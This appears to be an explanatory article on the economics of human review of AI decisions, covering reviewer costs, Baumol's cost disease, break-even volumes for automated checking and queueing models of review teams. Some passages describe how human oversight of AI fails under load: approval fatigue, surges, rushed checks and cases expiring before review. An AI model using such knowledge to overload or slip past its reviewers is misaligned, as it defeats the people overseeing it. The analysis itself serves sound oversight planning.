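# The Costs of Human Review in AI-Run Operations, and When Removing It Pays

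## What does it cost to have a person check an AI system's decision?

In human review, a person checks an AI system's decision or output, with the power to change it, before or after it takes effect. It is common wherever software handles cases in bulk. Social media companies employ moderators to check posts that an AI system has flagged, and banks employ analysts to read alerts from software that monitors payments. Insurers employ adjusters to look over claims, and software companies ask engineers to read code, including code that an AI system wrote, before it goes live. The review rate is the share of AI decisions that a person checks, and it ranges from all of them to a tiny fraction.

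Firms pay for human review mainly to catch errors. Its value depends on the loss per error, which is the harm in money terms from a wrong decision that takes effect, plus the cost of any later repair. Because reviewers miss some errors, the value also depends on the detection rate, the share of errors put in front of them that they notice and correct. Firms also use reviewers to meet legal duties. US banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau for financial crime, and they use staff to decide which transactions qualify (FinCEN, 2020). A reviewer can also answer for a decision to a customer or a court. Finally, reviewers produce labels, the recorded human judgments that firms use to train and test AI systems.

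### When the person acts

Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it, as when an adjuster must sign each payout. This delays good decisions as well as bad ones, but the reviewer can stop a bad decision before it causes any loss. Prior approval also costs the most of any arrangement, because a person reviews every case.

Escalation is narrower because the AI system passes a case to a person only when a rule requires it (for any claim above a set amount, say), its confidence is low, or somebody asks. Only those cases are delayed, but the reviewer can prevent harm only in those cases, and an AI system that is confident and wrong may not escalate its mistakes. Many escalated cases are false positives, meaning they were flagged as problems but turn out not to be, and these also take up the reviewer's time. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a survey in which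 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about 25 alerts per report, although several alerts can contribute to a single report.

Reviewing decisions after they take effect causes no delay. An hour or a month later, a person checks either every decision or an audit sample, which is a set drawn at random to estimate the overall error rate. By then, a wrong decision has already done some of its harm. The reviewer can still reverse it and stop the same mistake from recurring, which helps a great deal with a duplicate payment but very little with a leaked medical file.

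Real operations mix these arrangements. The UK communications regulator Ofcom describes a simplified moderation process in which software compares each upload with databases of known prohibited material and blocks any match. Everything else goes public, typically within seconds, and AI classifiers or user reports pick out suspect posts afterwards. A moderator who opens one of those posts is handling an escalated case that other users may already have seen.

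Appeals begin with the person affected. They come last, so they prevent the least, and they bring up only the errors that somebody notices and bothers to contest. A customer whom an insurer has overpaid, for example, has no reason to complain. The firm also can't control how many appeals it receives. Courthouse News reported that an appeals body under the EU's Digital Services Act received more than 24,000 complaints about platforms between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 qualified for review. There were nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. The body overturned the platform's decision in 70% of the more than 1,400 disputes over hate speech that platforms had declined to remove. That rate covers only contested decisions, so it is weak evidence of the error rate across all posts.

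### Building up the cost per review

The basic cost of a review is the time a case takes multiplied by the reviewer's loaded wage, which is pay plus benefits, management, premises and paid time away from cases, such as leave and meetings. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), US private employers paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and $14.07 benefits. Multiplying pay by 1.43 gives a first approximation of the loaded wage. A reviewer paid $25 an hour would cost about $36, and management and premises could plausibly bring that to $40.

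At $40 an hour, a case that takes three minutes to review costs 3/60 × $40 = $2.00. Business plans tend to use this figure, but it is too low because it leaves out the time reviewers spend waiting for cases, their training, and the checking of their work. The remaining costs, based on illustrative assumptions, are as follows.

- Idle time. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that cases take up. At 80%, each hour of work on cases requires 1.25 paid hours, and the cost rises to $2.50.
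- Quality control. If a colleague repeats 5% of the cases, that adds about 13 cents.
- Training. Two weeks of paid training costs 80 × $40 = $3,200. A reviewer with 1,700 available hours a year, at 80% utilisation and 20 cases an hour, gets through 27,200 cases. If the reviewer stays one year, training adds 12 cents a case; if the reviewer leaves after six months, 24 cents.
- Tools. Software at $100 a month per reviewer adds about 4 cents.

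With a stay of one year the total is $2.79. In general form:

cost per review = (m / 60) × (w / u) × (1 + q) + (T + S) / n

Here m is the minutes per case, w the loaded wage, u the utilisation and q the share of cases that a second person repeats. T is the cost of training one reviewer, n the number of cases the reviewer completes before leaving, and S the cost of the reviewer's tools over that time. On these assumptions the true cost is about 40% above the headline $2.00, mostly because of idle time. The minutes per case affect the cost most, and they vary enormously between kinds of work.

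### Times and wages in four kinds of work

Content moderators spend the least time on each decision. A researcher at the University of Queensland (2025) interviewed moderators in India who routinely received around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds each. They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time, so they probably missed more violations, which would offset part of what the employer saved in time. In Kenya, according to workers' accounts in Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*, moderators earned about $1.50 an hour and had 50 seconds per item. That is roughly 2 cents per item, before benefits and the outsourcing firm's margin.

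Slower moderation at American pay costs between $0.85 and $2.56 a post. Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* reports former moderators' claims of 100 to 300 items a day, with an expected error rate of 2% to 5%. Over eight hours, that is 1.6 to 4.8 minutes an item. The estimate uses customer service pay as a stand-in for moderators' wages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts at $46,590 a year, or about $32 an hour with benefits.

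Published figures for banks disagree, chiefly because they count different things. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that evaluating 5.56 million cases took banks about 1.8 million hours and cost $90.8 million, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). That is 20 minutes and $16.33 per case. A case here is an alert that was not dismissed at first review, so the estimate excludes the time analysts spend dismissing the others. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and divided the yearly hours of everyone who handles alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks by the number of reports filed. It found an average of 21.41 hours per report, compared with FinCEN's 1.98.

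The institute has an interest in a high number, but its method counts the work on alerts that don't lead to a report, which an operator also has to pay for. Dividing 21.41 hours by the 25 alerts per report in the survey that Mayer Brown cites gives about 50 minutes an alert. This is only a rough cross-check, since the two figures come from separate surveys and the hours include writing the reports.

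For insurance claims and code changes, the wage data are reliable but the review times are assumed. Claims adjusters earned a median of $37.50 an hour in May 2025. Software developers earned a median of $135,980 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $65 an hour. The table applies the 1.43 multiplier to both wages and assumes each review takes half an hour. A simple claim or a one-line code change takes far less time, and a disputed claim or a large change can take days.

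| Case | Time per case | Reviewer's cost per hour | Cost per review, before idle time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated post, Kenya | 50 seconds | $1.50, pay only | $0.02 | Workers' accounts in Zeale |
| Moderated post, US pay | 1.6 to 4.8 minutes | $32 | $0.85 to $2.56 | Estimate: time from claims in Gizmodo, wage from a similar job |
| Bank alert that has become a case | 20 minutes | $50 | $16 | FinCEN's estimate, from Sidley |
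| Insurance claim | 30 minutes | $54 | $27 | Estimate: pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, time assumed |
| Code change | 30 minutes | $93 | $47 | Estimate: pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, time assumed |

### The price of one AI decision

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI, for example, charges one rate for input tokens (what the model reads) and another for output tokens (what it writes). Suppose a decision takes 3,000 input tokens, enough for a few pages of policy and a short case file, and 500 output tokens for a verdict with reasons.

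Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). At those prices, a decision that uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.00055, about a twentieth of a cent. The same decision costs 1.1 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model that charges $2 and $10 per million tokens, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It costs 4.4 cents with either of the top models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are both priced at $8 and $40.

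A $2.00 human review therefore costs about 45 times as much as the decision on a top model, 180 times as much on Sol and 3,600 times as much on Luna. Discounts widen the gap. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists half-price rates for work submitted in batches, lower rates for input repeated across requests, such as a policy document, and a free moderation model.

The cost gap between people and models narrows when the reviewer's pay is low or the task is long. At 2 cents a post, the Kenyan moderator costs less than half as much as a top model at this token count, though still far more than Luna. Longer tasks cost more to run on a model because it uses more tokens at the same rate. If a complicated claim takes 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, Astra's price is $1.20. But the input alone is about 75,000 words, which would take a person about five hours just to read.

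The same prices apply to an AI reviewer, which checks another AI system's output without a person looking at the case. They also apply to AI-assisted review, in which a person still looks but an AI system sorts the cases, gathers evidence or suggests a verdict. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, spending a few cents on tokens to save one minute of their time saves 67 cents of labour.

### Costs per case and fixed costs

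The costs of reviewers' time and tokens grow with the number of cases. Other costs are mostly fixed. A firm pays roughly the same to buy or build the software that routes cases, write the policy that defines a wrong decision, and test each new model before relying on it, whether it handles ten thousand cases or ten million. FinCEN's survey of compliance costs covers both kinds. Money Laundering News' *Deregulation on the Horizon for Non-Bank Financial Institutions* (2025) quotes a list from it that includes staff who review alerts and investigate cases, which is mostly a cost per case, and maintenance of the monitoring system, which is mostly fixed.

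Fixed costs can be large. Mayer Brown notes that some money transmitters have reported spending millions of dollars to implement monitoring software. Most such firms still spend more on staff. In a survey by two financial technology groups, CFES and AFC, personnel was the largest part of spending on anti-money-laundering compliance, and nearly 40% of respondents put it above $1 million a year. Some of those employees write policy or prepare for audits, so not all of the personnel cost varies with the number of alerts.

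The distinction between fixed and per-case costs matters most when volume changes. A fixed cost of $1 million a year is $10 a case at 100,000 cases and 10 cents a case at 10 million, while the $2.79 review costs $2.79 at either volume. This is one reason review takes a growing share of the total as AI output becomes cheaper and more plentiful. A firm that dismisses its reviewers saves the $2.79 a case but still has to write the policy and test the models, and the testing may well cost more without reviewers to notice when a model starts to fail.

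## Why does human review take a growing share of costs as AI output becomes cheaper?

Review takes a growing share of costs mainly because the rest of the work gets cheaper. Suppose an AI system produces a case for $2.00 and a person reviews it for another $2.00. If the production cost falls to $0.02 and the reviewer's speed and pay stay the same, review rises from 50% of the total cost to 99%.

People often confuse this arithmetic with two other effects. When cases become cheaper, a firm may process more of them, which raises the total review bill. Reviewers' wages may also rise because other employers are paying more, which raises the cost of each review. Any of these three effects can occur without the others.

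### Cheaper production and higher volume

If production costs p per case, a review costs c and the review rate is ρ, then review's share of the cost per case is

share = ρc / (p + ρc)

As the production cost per case approaches zero, review's share of total cost approaches 100% at any review rate above zero, though a lower rate delays the rise. A firm that reviews 5% of its cases at $2.00 per review spends an average of 10 cents per case on review. That is under 5% of total cost when production costs $2.00 per case, and 83% when it costs $0.02.

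Once AI is cheap, further price cuts also save little. When every case is reviewed, the fall in the price of AI from $2.00 to $0.02 lowers the total from $4.00 to $2.02. Another hundredfold fall would save less than two cents.

Higher volume raises total review spending but does not by itself change the ratio of review cost to production cost. At a fixed review rate ρ and a cost of c per review, total review spending is ρcN for N cases. If a firm reviews every case at $2.00 each, growing from 100,000 cases to a million raises its review bill from $200,000 to $2 million.

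How much volume grows depends on the total price, including review. Suppose customers spend $400,000 whatever the price per case, and the firm charges what each case costs. They buy 100,000 cases at $4.00 and about 198,000 at $2.02. The review bill nearly doubles, to $396,000, while the production bill drops from $200,000 to about $4,000. A hundredfold fall in production cost has only about doubled output, because review now accounts for nearly all of the price.

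### Baumol's cost disease

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this wage effect in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), where they tried to explain why orchestras and theatres kept running short of money. In a passage quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they point out that a 45-minute Schubert quartet still takes three hours of labour across its four players, while the labour needed to make a car has fallen enormously. Musicians' pay has risen anyway because, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains, a quartet has to raise wages to keep players whom other employers would hire. Each performance therefore costs more for the same work.

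Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model with two sectors. Output per hour is constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a rate r in the progressive one:

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Here Y is output, L is labour, t is time, and a and b are constants. Labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same wage, W₀e^(rt), which rises in line with productivity in the progressive sector. Dividing the wage by output per hour gives the cost of one unit in each sector:

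C₁ = W₀e^(rt) / a and C₂ = W₀ / b

The stagnant sector's unit cost rises without limit, while the progressive sector's stays constant. The ratio between them, be^(rt)/a, does not depend on the wage, so the relative cost of the stagnant service would rise even if wages stayed flat, which is the arithmetic effect from the opening example. The wage assumption adds a rise in absolute cost. If wages grow by 2% a year and a review still takes the same amount of time, a $2.00 review costs $2.44 after ten years.

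The effect on employment depends on demand. If buyers keep dividing their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions, the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's and may eventually vanish. Baumol's examples include hand-worked furniture and the running of stately homes. If the two outputs instead stay in a fixed ratio, labour moves into the stagnant sector, whose share of all workers becomes Ke^(rt) / (1 + Ke^(rt)), where K depends on the ratio and e^(rt) is the factor by which the other sector's productivity has grown. A fixed review rate sets such a ratio. If review starts with half the labour (K = 1) and productivity in the rest of the work rises a hundredfold, review takes 100/101 of the labour, or 99%.

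The full cost disease applies to reviewers only if the time per review stays roughly constant and reviewers can leave for jobs where pay is rising. Baumol thought wages in different activities would move together in the long run, except where an activity was disappearing altogether. The firm must also keep buying reviews as they become more expensive, either because the law requires them or because the errors would cost more than the reviews. Even then, reviewers' pay follows wages in the wider labour market, so a hundredfold fall in the price of AI will not raise it a hundredfold.

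Baumol also distinguished work in which labour is only a means to the product from work in which labour is the product. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, whereas parents judge a school partly by how many pupils share a teacher. Review can be either kind of work. A bank that only wants to catch money launderers would accept any method that works, so better tools can reduce the labour. Where a law requires a person to consider each case, the firm has to buy that person's time, and the cost disease is much harder to avoid.

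### The same limit in time

Amdahl's law is the equivalent rule for time. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who observed in 1967 that the part of a computation that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a document takes 60 minutes to draft and 10 to review, and AI makes drafting s times faster, then

speed-up = 70 / (60/s + 10)

If a document takes an hour to draft and ten minutes to review, drafting ten times faster makes the whole job 4.4 times faster. Drafting sixty times faster makes it 6.4 times faster, and instant drafting makes it 7 times faster. Only a shorter review can raise that limit, and halving the review time to five minutes would raise it to 14. Hiring more reviewers lets a firm finish more documents in a day, but each document still takes ten minutes of somebody's time.

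The sevenfold ceiling holds only if every draft passes. If one draft in five fails and the reviewer has to read a replacement, review takes an average of 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes per finished document, and the ceiling drops to 5.6.

### The two cost curves of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to the whole economy (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). They rank tasks by difficulty, i, from 0 to 1, and give each task two costs. In the simpler version of their model these are

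cost to automate = i / K and cost to verify = w × t(i) / S

K stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w for the verifier's wage and S for the verifier's experience. The term t(i) is feedback latency, the time until the right answer is known. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail.

This cost to verify is much broader than the cost per review. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait for feedback, arguing that the verifier remains answerable for an undiscovered error. This probably overstates the cost of slow feedback, because a loan officer who approves a mortgage in an hour spends the next five years working on other loans. The remaining risk would be easier to measure as an expected loss.

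In the model, automating a task is worthwhile when it costs less than the wage, and checking it is affordable when verification costs less than a budget, B. Tasks that meet both conditions are in the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in the "runaway risk zone", where firms have an incentive to use AI without adequate oversight. People keep the tasks that are expensive to automate. Sorting product photographs might belong in the safe zone, and approving long-term loans in the risky one, since defaults can take years to appear.

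In the paper, "verification cost disease" refers to experts' pay. Experience makes a verifier faster, but the higher wage may outweigh the time saved. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check. Baumol's musicians earn more because productivity has risen elsewhere, whereas these experts earn more because they are scarce. The paper predicts that they will become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work in which people learn.

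Much of this is assumed. The core model takes the wage, the budget, the growth of computing power and the two cost formulas as inputs. Together they imply that the share of tasks worth automating reaches 100% as computing power grows, while the share that people can afford to verify, which caps the safe zone, does not grow with it. But the formula for verification cost has no term for computing power, so the widening gap follows almost directly from the assumption that more computing does not help people check. The paper describes verification cost disease as a possibility but does not derive it, since the wage is an input. It also does not derive the use of unchecked AI from a firm's comparison of savings with expected losses, because the amount of AI labour in the model simply grows with computing power.

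MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), the university's own publicity for the model, states that biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI work. This goes further than the model, in which more experience or faster feedback reduces the cost of checking. The authors recommend investing in both.

### Why the burden may not grow

AI can shorten reviews by gathering the evidence before the reviewer opens the case. Baumol noted that the jet airliner similarly made lecturers more productive by shortening the journey, even though the lecture took as long as before. At $40 an hour, cutting a review from three minutes to one lowers its cost from $2.00 to $0.67. With production at two cents, review would still be 97% of the total cost, but the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. The reviewer would have to finish in 1.8 seconds to bring review's share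 back to 50%.

Reviewers' wages need not rise either. If AI displaces people with similar skills, more applicants will compete for the review jobs that remain. Pay also depends on which parts of the reviewers' work AI takes over. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating the less expert parts of a job tends to raise pay and reduce employment, while automating the expert parts does the opposite. A moderator left with only the hard cases might therefore earn more. An analyst who only has to confirm an AI system's legal reasoning might earn less, because more people could do the job. A high share of costs for review is not evidence of Baumol's disease, because the share can stay high even while pay falls. If reviewers' pay fell by 2% a year, a $2.00 review would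 cost $1.63 after ten years, which would still be about 99% of the total cost of a case if the AI output cost two cents.

Review can take a larger share of costs even as the total cost falls. In the opening example, its share nearly doubled while the total cost of a case halved. Baumol made a related point about whole economies in a 2012 book, which Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold* quotes. He argued that even services that resist productivity growth benefit indirectly from progress elsewhere, because a richer society can afford more of them. An individual firm, however, keeps the saving only if its prices hold up. If a competitor skips review and charges ten cents, a firm that spends $2.00 on every review may lose the business.

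Finally, one check can cover several automated steps. Suppose an AI system reads a claim, decides whether the policy covers it and calculates the payment. A $2.00 check after each step costs $6.00, and a single check at the end costs $2.00. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a sequence a chain. If checking the last step takes time t, and the AI system completes each step correctly with probability q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected checking time is

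t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The worker checks only the final output, and the AI system repeats the whole chain of steps until that output is right. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often. In one of the paper's examples, a step takes 8 units of time by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 6 units and succeeds 70% of the time, so the step takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 units on average, and doing it by hand is faster. Two such steps in a row take 16 units by hand but only 6/0.49 = 12.2 on average as a chain, because they share a check.

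In a more extreme example, AI has success rates of 95%, 30% and 90% on three steps. Choosing the cheapest option for each step separately means people do the first two and AI does the last, for a total of 35.4 units. Chaining all three steps with AI costs 15.6 units, even though AI is bad at the middle one, because a check costs only 4 units, so the worker can reject about three attempts for each success and still spend less.

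This result relies on a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 90% of wrong outputs and never rejects good ones. About 74% of the chain's attempts are wrong, and a tenth of those would pass review, so roughly 22% of accepted outputs would contain an error, compared with about 1% for the last step alone. In the model, checking a long chain also takes the same time as checking its last step. The authors acknowledge that this time could grow with the chain's length. Here it could rise from 4 to about 9 units before the advantage over the 35.4-unit arrangement disappeared.

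Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent in a workflow, as the model predicts. But their data do not include how long anyone spent checking, so the saving is still theoretical.

### The volume at which automated checking pays

A firm can also invest in an AI reviewer, which replaces a cost per case with a largely fixed cost. Human review of N cases costs cN. Suppose the AI reviewer costs F over its lifetime plus a per case, removes a share s of the human reviews, and lets through extra errors that cost ℓ per case. The total is then F + aN + (1 − s)cN + ℓN. The two options cost the same at

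N* = F / (sc − a − ℓ)

Above N* the investment pays. If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does.

For F, the table uses Li and colleagues' estimate of the engineering cost of a custom AI system, which is about $3.49 million over five years. This includes $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, with future costs discounted at 5%. The table also uses the costs per review and AI prices worked out earlier, and assumes that the AI reviewer replaces all human review and makes no extra errors.

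| Review replaced | Cost per review | AI cost per case | Break-even over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated post, Kenya | $0.02 | $0.00055 | 180 million cases |
| Three-minute review, US pay | $2.79 | $0.044 | 1.27 million |
| Bank alert that has become a case | $16 | $0.044 | 218,000 |
| Code change | $47 | $1.20 | 76,000 |

For the three-minute review, the break-even volume of 1.27 million cases over five years is about 254,000 a year, or the work of nine full-time reviewers. Discounting the savings at 5% raises it to about 293,000 a year. If people still had to handle a fifth of the cases, the five-year volume would rise to 1.59 million. Extra errors matter more, because if the AI reviewer let through one more error per hundred cases, at a loss of $300 each, the added $3.00 per case would exceed the savings on review, and no volume would be enough to break even.

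The fixed-cost estimate is probably too high for many firms. Li and colleagues took it from an IBM forecasting project and adjusted it for inflation. A firm that sends its cases to an off-the-shelf model might spend far less. With a fixed cost of $100,000, the three-minute review would break even at about 36,000 cases.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls the break-even point the "minimum viable scale" and illustrates it with a bakery. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time inspecting ingredients, so automating the inspection could save about $14,000 a year. At Li and colleagues' fixed cost, the bakery would need around 240 bakers to break even.

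Few firms are that large, so it matters whether they can share a system. Li and colleagues looked at visual tasks that AI could technically do and estimated what share of them, measured by pay, would be worth automating. When each firm had to build its own system, the share was 10.8%, of which 8.4 percentage points came from partial automation, with people finishing the work. When one system served the whole economy, the share was 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. They treat this figure as an upper bound because it assumes that the same task is alike everywhere. Even so, it weakens their broader conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. In their model, people keep part of the work largely because the last gains in accuracy are expensive, and a supplier with enough customers can afford them.

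## How many cases can a review team handle before a backlog forms?

The cost estimates so far assume that cases take up 80% of reviewers' available time. The other 20% is idle time, which adds 50 cents to a three-minute review but keeps cases from piling up. Ten reviewers who each clear ten cases an hour can handle at most 100 an hour. If 80 arrive each hour, the average case waits about 1.2 minutes. At 95 an hour the wait is 9.9 minutes, and at 99 it is 58 minutes.

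### Arrivals, capacity and Little's law

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that come in per hour, and the service rate, μ, is the number that one busy reviewer clears per hour. A team of c reviewers has a capacity of cμ, and its utilisation is

ρ = λ / (cμ)

When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows by the difference. At 105 cases an hour, the team of ten ends an eight-hour day 40 cases behind and a five-day week 200 behind. If arrivals then drop to 95, the team clears only five backlogged cases an hour and needs another full week to catch up.

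Queues also form below capacity, because cases arrive irregularly and reviewers can't save idle time for later. Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour and 20 extra cases arrive at once. If 80 cases normally arrive each hour, the team clears the extra 20 in an hour. With 95 normal arrivals it needs four hours, and with 99 it needs 20, by which time another burst has probably arrived. As utilisation approaches 100%, both the recovery time and the average wait grow without limit.

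Little's law connects the wait to the size of the backlog:

L = λW

Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, as long as the queue is stable in the long run. If 100 cases arrive per hour and 300 are usually waiting, the average wait is three hours.

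### The Erlang C formula

Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer, developed the standard model of a team with one shared queue while working on telephone exchanges. In his model, cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. No case leaves before somebody has reviewed it. Let R = λ/μ be the load, which is the average number of reviewers busy at any moment. The Erlang C formula, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) set out in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, gives the probability P that a new case has to wait:

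P = A / (A + (1 − ρ)S)

where A = R^c / c! and S = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)!

The average wait is then P / (cμ − λ). At 80 arrivals an hour, R is 8, A is about 296 and S is about 2,136, so P = 296 / (296 + 427) = 0.41 and the average wait is 0.41/20 of an hour, or 1.2 minutes. The table's last column shows what the ten reviewers cost per case at $40 an hour each.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Average wait | Average number waiting | Cost per case |
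|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 1.6 | $5.00 |
| 90 | 90% | 67% | 4.0 minutes | 6 | $4.44 |
| 95 | 95% | 83% | 9.9 minutes | 16 | $4.21 |
| 99 | 99% | 96% | 58 minutes | 95 | $4.04 |

Going from 95 to 99 arrivals saves 17 cents a case and adds 48 minutes to the average wait, bringing it to 58 minutes. These are long-run averages. At 99% utilisation, a queue that starts empty takes hundreds of working hours to settle, so the wait in any one week could be much shorter or longer.

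### Uneven arrivals and uneven cases

Real cases are often less regular than Erlang's. An AI system that works through insurance claims overnight may deliver all its doubtful ones at 8 a.m. The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that allows for this. For a single reviewer,

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (vₐ + vₛ)/2 × τ

Here τ is the average review time, vₐ measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are, and vₛ measures how uneven the review times are. Each v is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, and both equal 1 under Erlang's assumptions.

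A reviewer who gets nine cases an hour, averaging six minutes each, is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 minutes. If every case took exactly six minutes, vₛ would be zero and the wait would halve to 27 minutes. If arrivals came in bursts, with vₐ = 4 and vₛ still 1, the wait would be 135 minutes, or 2.5 times the original 54. A common extension to teams multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same factor, so these bursts would lengthen the ten reviewers' wait at 95 arrivals an hour from 9.9 minutes to about 25.

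AI can shorten the average review while making review times more uneven. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare a task that takes a person about an hour by hand with one that AI drafts and a person checks for half an hour. In 15% of the AI cases, an error gets past the reviewer and causes more than two hours of repairs. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but vₛ, the measure of variability, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI-assisted work has the shorter wait, because the manual queue is so near its limit that the shorter average time matters more than the unevenness. A firm that measures only average handling time would miss the longer queue at low volume, and would also miss the repairs if another department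 makes them.

### Why large teams need proportionally less slack

When arrivals are independent, the number of cases in progress typically varies by about the square root of the load. A buffer of that size therefore gives similar protection to a small team or a large one. This is square-root staffing:

reviewers = R + β√R

A higher β shortens waits. Erlang had studied the rule earlier, according to *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017), but Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt formalized it in 1981. They proved that under this rule the share of cases that wait settles at a value between 0 and 1 as the team grows. If slack grows more slowly than the square root, nearly every case ends up waiting, and if it grows faster, almost none do. With β = 1, roughly a quarter of cases wait at each of the sizes below.

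| Arrivals per hour | Load, in reviewers | Reviewers needed | Slack over load | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 10% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% | 99% |

Between the last two rows, volume grows a hundredfold and headcount about 92-fold. A larger team can avoid most idle time, but each case still takes six minutes to review. For the $2.00 review from earlier, the cost including idle time would fall from $2.67 in the smallest team to $2.02 in the largest.

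A small forecasting error can also overload the largest team. It can handle 101,000 cases an hour, so a backlog forms if 102,000 arrive instead of the expected 100,000, an error of only 2%.

### Where the standard model fails

AI systems often need help at the same time for the same reason. A faulty update or a new document format affects every copy of a model at once. A power cut can also cause a surge, as when a blackout in San Francisco led many robotaxis to request remote help together. Suppose a bad update doubles the escalations to the team of 110 for two hours. The team can clear 1,100 cases an hour but receives 2,000, so 1,800 are waiting when the fault ends. With arrivals back at 1,000 an hour, the backlog takes another 18 hours to clear. To avoid it, the firm would have needed 200 reviewers, half of them idle on a normal day. A large team needs proportionally as many extra reviewers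 for such a surge as a small one, because a shared fault multiplies the whole load.

Reviewers may also work faster when the queue is long. If 110 cases an hour reach the team of ten, the backlog should grow by ten an hour. But if the reviewers spend five minutes on each case instead of six, they can handle 120 an hour and the queue stays short. If 5% of the cases are wrong and the faster pace lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%, the number of missed errors doubles from about 0.55 to 1.1 an hour, while waiting times still look normal.

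Bartolucci and Vivo work out when such haste would be the cheapest choice. In their model a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability π that it is wrong, and checks it properly only if

π > θ / (κK)

K is the loss per error, κ is how quickly checking removes the risk, and θ is the cost of making other cases wait while the reviewer spends more time on this one. The best checking time for a draft with probability π of being wrong is ln(κKπ/θ) / κ, which falls as θ rises. In the worked example, an increase in risky drafts lengthens the queue and roughly triples θ. The minimum risk of error that justifies checking a draft then rises from 11% to 33%, and a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong gets 13 minutes of attention instead of 46. Reviewers therefore check each draft less thoroughly when more drafts are likely to contain errors. The numbers are illustrative, and the rule works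 only if it values delay accurately. A manager who sets strict targets for waiting times in effect raises θ, perhaps well beyond what delay costs the firm.

Fatigue may have a similar effect even without a queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless actions and starts approving by habit, so a system that asks for approval more often can let more bad actions through. The study involved no human subjects. The Indian moderators mentioned earlier tended to choose the quickest decision, which is more direct evidence of what heavy loads do.

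Finally, cases can expire before anyone reviews them. Most people who will ever see a harmful post may have seen it before a moderator opens it, and a bank can recall a payment only for a limited time. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to escalations and counts human oversight as ineffective if the average wait exceeds the time in which somebody can still reverse the action. That test is too lenient because many cases can miss the deadline even when the average wait meets it. In Erlang's model, the probability of waiting longer than t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). At 95 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 9.9 minutes, but 36% of cases wait longer than ten minutes. If the firm removes expired cases from the queue, the backlog also understates how many cases needed a person.

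### Ways to shorten the queue, and what each gives up

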